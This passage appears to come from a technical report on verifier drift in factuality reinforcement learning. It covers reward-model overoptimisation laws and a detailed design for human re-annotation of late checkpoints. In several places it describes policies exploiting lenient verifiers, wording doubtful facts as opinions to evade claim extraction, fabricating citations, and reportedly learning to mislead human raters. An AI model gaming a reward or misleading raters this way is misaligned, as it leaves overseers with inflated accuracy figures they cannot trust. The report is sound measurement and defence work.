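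- **Abstention.** A policy can also leave out a doubtful claim, as the Binary RAR policy seems to have done in biographies.

GRPO also rewards whole answers, so a compound error gains less if it appears alongside claims that the verifier rejects.

### A change in the mix, or a change within a type

Let m_k be the share of false claims that belong to type k, and s_k the false-support rate for that type. The overall rate is s = Σ m_k s_k, and its change between two checkpoints splits exactly into two parts:

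Δs = Σ Δm_k · s̄_k + Σ m̄_k · Δs_k,

where a bar means the average of the early and late values. The first part is the change in the mix of claim types, and the second is the change in accuracy within a type. In the example above, the second part is zero.

In a real run, both the mix of false claims and the verifier's accuracy on compound claims could change. For example, if compound claims grow from 10% to 30% of false claims and the verifier's acceptance of them rises from 40% to 50%, the false-support rate rises from 8.5% to 18.5%. Of these 10 points, 8 come from the change in mix and 2 from lower accuracy on compound claims.

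If only the mix of claim types has changed, the verifier's old error rate for each type still applies, and developers can reweight those rates to fit the new text. If accuracy within a type has changed, they need new labels, which the next section covers. Which change they see depends on how finely they define the types. If three-part claims replace two-part ones and both count as "compound", a change in the mix will look like a change in accuracy within that type.

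The rubric runs by Mahmoud and colleagues don't fit the simple selection example well. In the example, compound claims make up 47% of the accepted errors before training and 88% after one round. In the rubric runs, the shares of the three error types stayed nearly constant, so selection between them can't explain much of the growth in errors. The weak verifier may have been about equally lenient towards all three, or the policy's answers may have come closer to meeting the criteria, which would make each type of error harder to spot. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions.

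### A law for overoptimisation

The best-known measurements of how quickly a reward becomes less accurate during training come from reward models, which predict human preferences with a single score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then trained a policy against one of these smaller models and used the gold model's score as the true reward.

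Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. With the true reward set to 0 at the start, reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α governs the early gain and β how quickly further training erodes it. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1. The whole gain is gone when d is e times its value at the peak, or when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large.

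Small changes in β greatly change the KL divergence at which the true reward peaks. If α/β is 3, the peak is at about 55. Lowering β by a fifth moves it to about 245. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a lower β and nearly the same α, so a moderately better reward model could considerably delay the decline in true reward.

They chose the formula after trying several others, and fitted it to reinforcement-learning runs with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, general instructions as prompts and no KL penalty. It probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. For a simpler method that picks the best of n answers, they found d(α − βd) instead. They proposed that form from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Rafailov and colleagues later fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences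 as the true reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

Nobody has published such a fit for a factuality run, and the law does not describe verifier error directly. True reward can rise while the false-support rate also rises, as in the earlier case where the policy improved and the rate tripled. Drift may therefore begin well before true reward peaks. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Under their assumptions, random noise in the reward model wastes some of the optimisation but cannot make true reward fall.

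They found no clean rule for how the amount of labelled data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Under this rule, doubling the labels raises the useful KL divergence by only about 0.7. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by choosing among stored answers and reweighting them, without training a policy. For their smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well.

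### Refitting the reward model during training

If unfamiliar text causes the decline, a reward model refitted to the policy's current text should delay it. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this without collecting new labels. They periodically retrained the reward model on the original labelled pairs, with more weight on pairs that the current policy was likely to write. The weight is

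π(y⁺)π(y⁻) / [π₀(y⁺)π₀(y⁻)],

where π is the current policy, π₀ the initial one, and y⁺ and y⁻ the preferred and rejected answers.

A small demonstration used two-dimensional actions instead of text, so the reward model's accuracy could be measured directly. The accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose at first, then began to fall. Refitting the reward model restored its accuracy. In a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the full method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds and judged by a gold model.

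Another experiment makes the language-model result harder to interpret:

| Training method | Win rate, one seed |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| Original reward model, KL penalty measured from a more recent policy | 67.5% |
| Refitted reward model and new KL reference | 71.7% |

About two-thirds of the gain came without refitting, so the original reward model must still have been useful further from the initial policy than standard training went. The remaining 4.2 points are not much larger than the differences between seeds in the main experiment.

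The reweighting was also very mild. Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them stable, so a pair that had become a million times more likely counted for at most 1.4% more. Some of the remaining gain may therefore have come from retraining itself. The demonstration is good evidence that distribution shift can ruin a reward model, but the summarisation results are weaker evidence of how much damage it did there.

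In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update part of the reward model at every step and feed it the policy's internal activations, whereas the probe study scored text with a frozen copy of the base model. Their method improved win rates on general instructions by 5.2 to 8.0 points. But the reward model learns from pairs it has ranked itself, so if it is confidently wrong about a kind of answer, the update will tend to reinforce the mistake.

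Among claim verifiers, reweighting old labels could work for the probes and for KLCF's truthfulness model, which learned from the base model's text. It would not help a general model that is only prompted to judge claims.

### Why step counts do not transfer

Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. How far each step moves the policy depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the starting point, so 200 steps in one run may move the policy as far as 50 or 2,000 steps in another.

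KnowRL, one of the five methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, gives 2 points for a correct short answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Declining therefore has a higher expected score than answering whenever the chance of being right is below two-thirds. The table shows how often the policy declined in each fifth of training.

| Start and learning rate | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
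|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No imitation stage, 0.00001 | 7% | 14% | 34% | 93% | 97% |
| No imitation stage, 0.0001 | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After imitation, 0.00001 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| After imitation, 0.0001 | 1% | 16% | 85% | 99% | 98% |

These are refusals, not verifier errors, and the runs also differed in how many added weights they trained. But under essentially the same incentive, the policy collapsed almost immediately, late in training, or not at all, depending on the run.

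Much of the change can also happen before reinforcement learning starts. In the same study's version of Meta's method, the base model declined to answer 81% of a set of short factual questions. That rate fell to 42% after the imitation stage and was 41% after 400 GRPO steps. FAITH's three-word biographies also date from its imitation stage, before which its biographies averaged 274 words. An audit that starts at the first reinforcement-learning checkpoint would miss both changes.

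The rubric runs used about four times the learning rate of Meta's run and 16 answers per prompt instead of 4. The peak at step 250 under the weak medical verifier therefore doesn't indicate when a similar decline would begin in Meta's run.

A KL penalty slows the policy's movement away from the initial model. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping, because the true reward at a given KL divergence was the same with or without it, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the set-up with open models and made a quarter of the labels wrong. With a single reward model, preventing the decline in true reward took a penalty weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. When five reward models scored each answer and the policy received the lowest score,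 a weight of 0.01 was enough.

A policy can also improve more slowly when trained against a stronger verifier, which is why Coste and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps instead of 3,000 with their largest reward model. Comparing verifiers after the same number of steps can therefore make the stronger one look better than it is. This probably doesn't explain the rubric results, since the policy trained with the strong verifier also improved more on HealthBench in the same number of steps.

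Within one method, KL divergence measures progress better than the number of steps does, but it isn't reliable for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning reached a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n selection did for a similar gain. A policy could rewrite every sentence in a new style, producing a large KL divergence, without affecting the verifier's errors, or it could make those errors much more common by changing only a few dates, producing a small KL divergence.

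## How to re-annotate late-training outputs

To find out whether a verifier has begun to make more mistakes, people have to label claims from several checkpoints of one run and compare their labels with the verifier's verdicts, because neither the number of steps nor the KL divergence shows this. Nobody has published such a study for a factuality run. The design below would measure the false-support rate precisely enough to detect a doubling from 10% to 20%.

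### Prompts and checkpoints

The policy should answer the same 1,000 or so prompts at every checkpoint, with the same generation settings. Verifiers are less accurate on some subjects than others, so changing the prompts could change the error rates even if training had no effect. Half of the prompts should come from the training set, where the policy has had repeated feedback from the verifier, and half should be new to the policy.

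The first two sets of answers should come from the base model and from the model after any imitation stage, since some policies change most before reinforcement learning starts. Later sets should come from checkpoints at steps 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 and at the end of the run. This spacing would closely cover the early period, when answer length changed most in Meta's run.

Answers take little space to store, so developers can save them at every checkpoint and at first label only those from the base model and the last checkpoint. If the verifier's error rates on the two sets differ, they can label answers from the checkpoints in between to see when the change began. The second round of labeling should repeat some claims from the first to check whether the annotators have become stricter or more lenient.

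### Scoring every answer on the same dates

Developers should use one fixed version of the verifier to score all the answers after training, in random order. They should not reuse the verdicts from training, because search results change over a run lasting weeks, and a company that hosts a model can update it without notice.

In Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a language model with web search judged 31,980 citations that open models had written. Partway through, the share it labeled fabricated rose from 37% to 49% and stayed near 50% to the end, though the mix of citations had barely changed. For questions about well-known real works, the share it labeled real fell from 66% to 55%. Naboulsi could not establish the cause. Because the judge scored citations from different checkpoints in mixed order, the shift affected all training stages about equally. If it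 had scored one checkpoint after another, the shift would have looked like an effect of training.

A set of claims with known labels can reveal such a shift. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the current judge re-score a fixed set of human-labelled items at regular intervals. The product under test can't affect those items, so their scores can change only if the judge does. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. With a claim verifier, new search results could also change the scores. Re-scoring the same items with saved search results would separate the two causes.

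The list of claims should also be saved so that the annotators and the verifier judge the same one. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports that two scoring runs on the same answers produced identical claim lists for fewer than half of them.

### What the annotators see

Claims from all checkpoints go into one shuffled queue, without the checkpoint's name or the verifier's verdict. An annotator who expects answers from late checkpoints to be better may check them less carefully. Seeing the verdict also influences annotators, as *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges about its own labelling form.

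Style can still reveal which checkpoint produced an output, so annotators should judge the extracted claim on its own before they see the original sentence and check that the claim matches it. At the end, they can guess whether each claim came from early or late in training, and the blinding has failed if they guess better than chance.

Annotators also need to search for their own evidence, because the verifier's search results can mislead them too. After deciding whether a claim is true, they can open the verifier's results and give a second label for whether those results support it. For a claim that the verifier accepted, the two labels together show what happened:

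| Is the claim true? | Do the verifier's results support it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The verdict was right |
| Yes | No | The verdict was right, but the evidence did not justify it |
| No | Yes | The search results were misleading |
| No | No | The verifier misread the results |

The 300-claim audit could detect only misreadings. Misleading results call for better sources, while misreadings call for a better judge.

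### Claims that nobody can settle

Annotators should mark a claim as unsettled if a fair search doesn't decide it, and record the reason, such as vague wording, conflicting sources or a paywall. When Naboulsi's judge rechecked 6,852 citations, it could not settle 188, and its explanations for at least 45 of those mentioned blocked access. The share was highest for medical citations. A policy that moved towards subjects with paywalled sources would therefore produce more unsettled claims, even if its accuracy stayed the same.

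Leaving out unsettled claims can hide a lot of uncertainty in the false-support rate, which is the share of false claims that the verifier accepts. Suppose the verifier accepts 820 of 1,000 claims, of which 10 are false and 30 unsettled. Of the 180 it rejects, 90 are false and 20 unsettled. Without the unsettled claims, the false-support rate is 10 in 100, or 10%. If all the unsettled accepted claims are false and all the unsettled rejected ones are true, the rate is 40 in 130, or 31%. If the unsettled accepted claims are all true and the unsettled rejected ones are all false, it is 10 in 120, or 8%. The study should report this range, and specialists should spend most of their time on the unsettled claims that the verifier accepted.

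### Reading whole answers

A false statement that the extraction step drops never reaches the verifier, so it doesn't count in the false-support rate. If extraction drops 10% of false statements and the verifier accepts 20% of the rest, 28% of false statements go undetected. Training could increase the share that extraction drops. For example, VeriScore's instructions exclude opinions and hypotheticals, so a policy might be rewarded for wording doubtful facts that way.

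To check the claim extractor, two people should read about 50 whole answers per checkpoint and mark every factual statement before they see the list of extracted claims. Comparing their marks with the list shows which statements the extractor missed or distorted, and which items on the list are repeats or not claims. The readers can also mark statements that don't answer the prompt, to measure filler. If answers average 30 statements and 90% of those are true, 50 answers contain about 150 false statements. If the extractor misses 10% of false statements, that sample is enough to estimate the rate to within about 5 percentage points.

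### How many claims to label

To detect a rise in the false-support rate from s₁ to s₂ with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, each checkpoint needs about

n = 7.84 × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₂ − s₁)²

false claims. For a rise from 10% to 20%, n is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200. A rise from 10% to 15% would take about 680.

The number of claims to label depends on how rare false ones are, so it grows as the policy improves. If 45% of the base model's claims are true, annotators need to label about 360 random claims to find 200 false ones. If 90% of the trained policy's claims are true, they need to label about 2,000.

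The estimate depends mainly on the false claims that the verifier accepts, and oversampling rejected claims to save money finds few of these. Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of false claims and rejects 10% of true ones. At 90% true precision, half of its rejections are false claims, but only 1.2% of its acceptances are. A sample of 400 rejected and 400 accepted claims would contain about 205 false ones, but the verifier would have accepted only about five of them.

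The reweighting formula from the 300-claim audit makes this precise. Let f be the false share of accepted claims and g the false share of rejected ones. With n_a accepted and n_r rejected claims labelled, the standard error of the estimated false-support rate is about

s(1 − s) √[(1 − f)/(n_a f) + (1 − g)/(n_r g)].

Here the first term under the root is 81/n_a and the second is 1/n_r, so the estimate is most precise with nine accepted claims for every rejected one. The last row of the table adds a second automatic check, described below.

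| Claims labelled | Accepted | Rejected | False claims found | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 1,640 | 360 | 200 | 2.1 points |
| 800, half from each verdict | 400 | 400 | 205 | 4.1 points |
| 2,000, best split by verdict | 1,800 | 200 | 122 | 2.0 points |
| 1,000, with a second check | 850 | 150 | 116 | 2.0 points |

With 800 claims split evenly by verdict at each checkpoint, the chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 20% drops to about a third. Even the best split is hardly better than random sampling.

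A second, stronger checker saves much more labeling if it can point to doubtful claims among those the verifier accepted. Suppose that, for every 1,000 claims, the verifier accepts 820, of which 10 are false, and the checker doubts 60 of the 820, including 8 of the false ones. Annotators could then label 300 doubted claims, 550 other accepted claims and 150 rejected ones, and weight each group by its real size. This gives an equally precise estimate with half the labels. But the 550 would contain only one or two false claims, and each one found would move the estimate by more than a percentage point.

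Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found a similar risk when they estimated average quality. Labelling more items from some groups than others sometimes gave large gains, but it increased the error when a judge gave confident scores to items whose human labels varied. Their safest starting point was to group items by automatic score and sample each group in proportion to its size.

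Naboulsi's study shows that trusting accepted items can lead to underestimating fabrication. Its first-stage database check marked some citations as real, and the original plan did not have the judge recheck them. When Naboulsi hand-checked 20 of these, only 12 were correct. Rechecking the 6,852 citations that might have been wrongly accepted raised the estimated rate at which trained models fabricated citations when asked for sources from 57% to 74%.

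Claims from the same answer are not fully independent. If each answer contributes three false claims and the verdicts on them have a correlation of 0.2, the study needs 40% more claims. Taking at most two claims per answer keeps this increase small. The confidence intervals should be calculated by resampling whole prompts, together with their answers from every checkpoint. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) similarly resamples whole papers instead of single comments.

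With five checkpoints, 2,000 claims each and two annotators per claim, the study needs 20,000 judgments. At five minutes per judgment and $20 an hour, annotation would cost about $33,000. A second check with half as many claims would cost half as much. The labels identify which claims are false, so the same data can also be used for the decomposition by claim type.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction and old error rates

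For developers who can't collect 2,000 labels per checkpoint, the Rogan–Gladen correction from the first section is not a reliable substitute, because verifier drift changes the error rates it depends on. The correction needs no labels from the new text if s and r are already known. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased when the share of true items changes, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same.

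Suppose true precision is 70% both before and after training, and the verifier rejects 10% of true claims throughout. Its false-support rate rises from 10% to 30%:

| | Before training | After training | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True precision | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 |
| Reported by the verifier | 66.0% | 72.0% | 6.0 points |
| Corrected with the old error rates | 70.0% | 77.5% | 7.5 points |

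The correction enlarges the false gain because it divides the change in reported precision by 1 − r − s, which is 0.8 here. A weaker verifier makes this divisor smaller, so the distortion is greater.

In the biology comparison from the first section, Fiedler found that correcting one judge's verdicts with the same error rates for both models made the result much worse. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. After the correction, the estimate was 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included the true difference, but it ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 ahead, which is too wide to show which model was better.

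The formula can also fail with few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one error rate was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects, so the correction had no flags to work from. The paper also warns against mixing units. For instance, an error rate for whole answers cannot correct verdicts on single claims.

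### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines fresh human labels with many automatic verdicts, without assuming anything about the verifier's error rates. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, explain the method and extend it to separate groups of items. For precision, the estimate is

average verdict on all claims + average of (human label − verdict) on the labelled claims,

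where "true" and "supported" count as 1 and everything else as 0. The second term measures the verifier's bias on the text in question.

In the first section's example, a policy's true precision was 80%, the verifier accepted 84% of its claims, and the Rogan–Gladen formula with old error rates gave an estimate of 91.4%. Suppose people label 500 random claims from this policy and find 80% true, while the verifier accepts 83% of the same claims. The verifier's acceptance rate is 3 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 84 − 3, or 81%.

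A refinement called PPI++ gives the verdicts less weight when they are less informative:

human average + λ × (verifier average on all claims − verifier average on labelled claims).

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the verifier. Drift then makes the verdicts less useful but does not bias the result. In that example, 500 labels plus the verdicts would be as precise as about 970 labels alone before training, but only about 560 after the false-support rate had tripled to 60%.

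The claims to label must be a random sample from the checkpoint under test, or a sample with known weights. The labels must come from a source other than the verifier. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) describes an image-generation experiment in which a frozen judge agreed less with an outside panel as the policy changed. Refitting the judge on its own labels gave only brief recoveries, each weaker than the last.

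Fresh labels don't make up for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology case, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Adding the correction also helps little when the sample already uses the verifier's scores. After Liu and colleagues grouped items into ten score ranges, the best fixed correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

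Prediction-powered inference with the verifier's own verdicts can estimate precision but not the false-support rate. Estimating that rate requires predicting which accepted claims are false, and a second system has to make those predictions because the verifier accepted all of these claims.

### Annotator error on fluent text

Because nearly all accepted claims are true, even careful annotators can distort the false-support rate. In the 90% precision example, the verifier accepts 810 true claims and 10 false ones out of every 1,000 claims. If annotators catch every false claim but also mark 1% of true claims as false, they record about 18 false supports instead of 10, which raises the estimated rate from 10% to 17%. At 3%, the estimate is 27%. If the annotators' error rate on true claims rose from 1% to 3%, the change would look like drift even if the verifier were stable.

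Mistakes in the other direction hide drift, if late answers contain more false claims that both people and the verifier miss.

Two annotators should judge each claim independently, and a third should settle disagreements. Anyone who marks a claim as false should cite a source that contradicts it, and a colleague should recheck a sample of the claims that both annotators marked as true. Naboulsi was the only annotator in the citation study, so its error rates include an unknown number of annotation mistakes.

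The queue should also contain claims with known answers, some written in the base model's style and others in the late policy's. These show directly whether annotators do worse on late text. At least 300 true claims per style are necessary, because a 2% error rate would produce only about six mistakes in 300.

A stronger worry is that training on human preferences makes models better at misleading human raters. Wen and colleagues reported this effect in a 2024 study, but researchers who tried to replicate it dispute the finding. When they restored source text that the original set-up had cut off, accuracy on one task rose during training instead of falling. They did not repeat the tests with human raters.

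### When a panel of models can replace people

A panel of language models can label every checkpoint cheaply, but its labels must match human labels on the trained policy's text, and agreement within the panel doesn't establish that. On the untrained model's answers, each model in Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. Their macro-F1 against human experts was much lower, at about 80, although the measures and texts differ.

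Human annotators should therefore label claims from the base model, a middle checkpoint and the last checkpoint, and the panel should judge the same claims using its own searches. If both of the panel's error rates are similar at all three, it can reasonably label claims from the checkpoints in between. If they differ, its verdicts can still help find doubtful claims and serve as the second system in prediction-powered inference, with human labels at each checkpoint.

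Similar error rates justify using the panel to look for large changes, but not small ones. In Fiedler's mathematics comparison, the judge's quality did not differ significantly between the two models. But a correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, a statistically significant gap, when it was really 0.3 points ahead.

Developers should also keep the panel's scores out of the reward and exclude models closely related to the training verifier from the panel. If they use the panel's scores to choose which checkpoint to release, people should label new answers from that checkpoint, because choosing this way favours text that the panel overrates.
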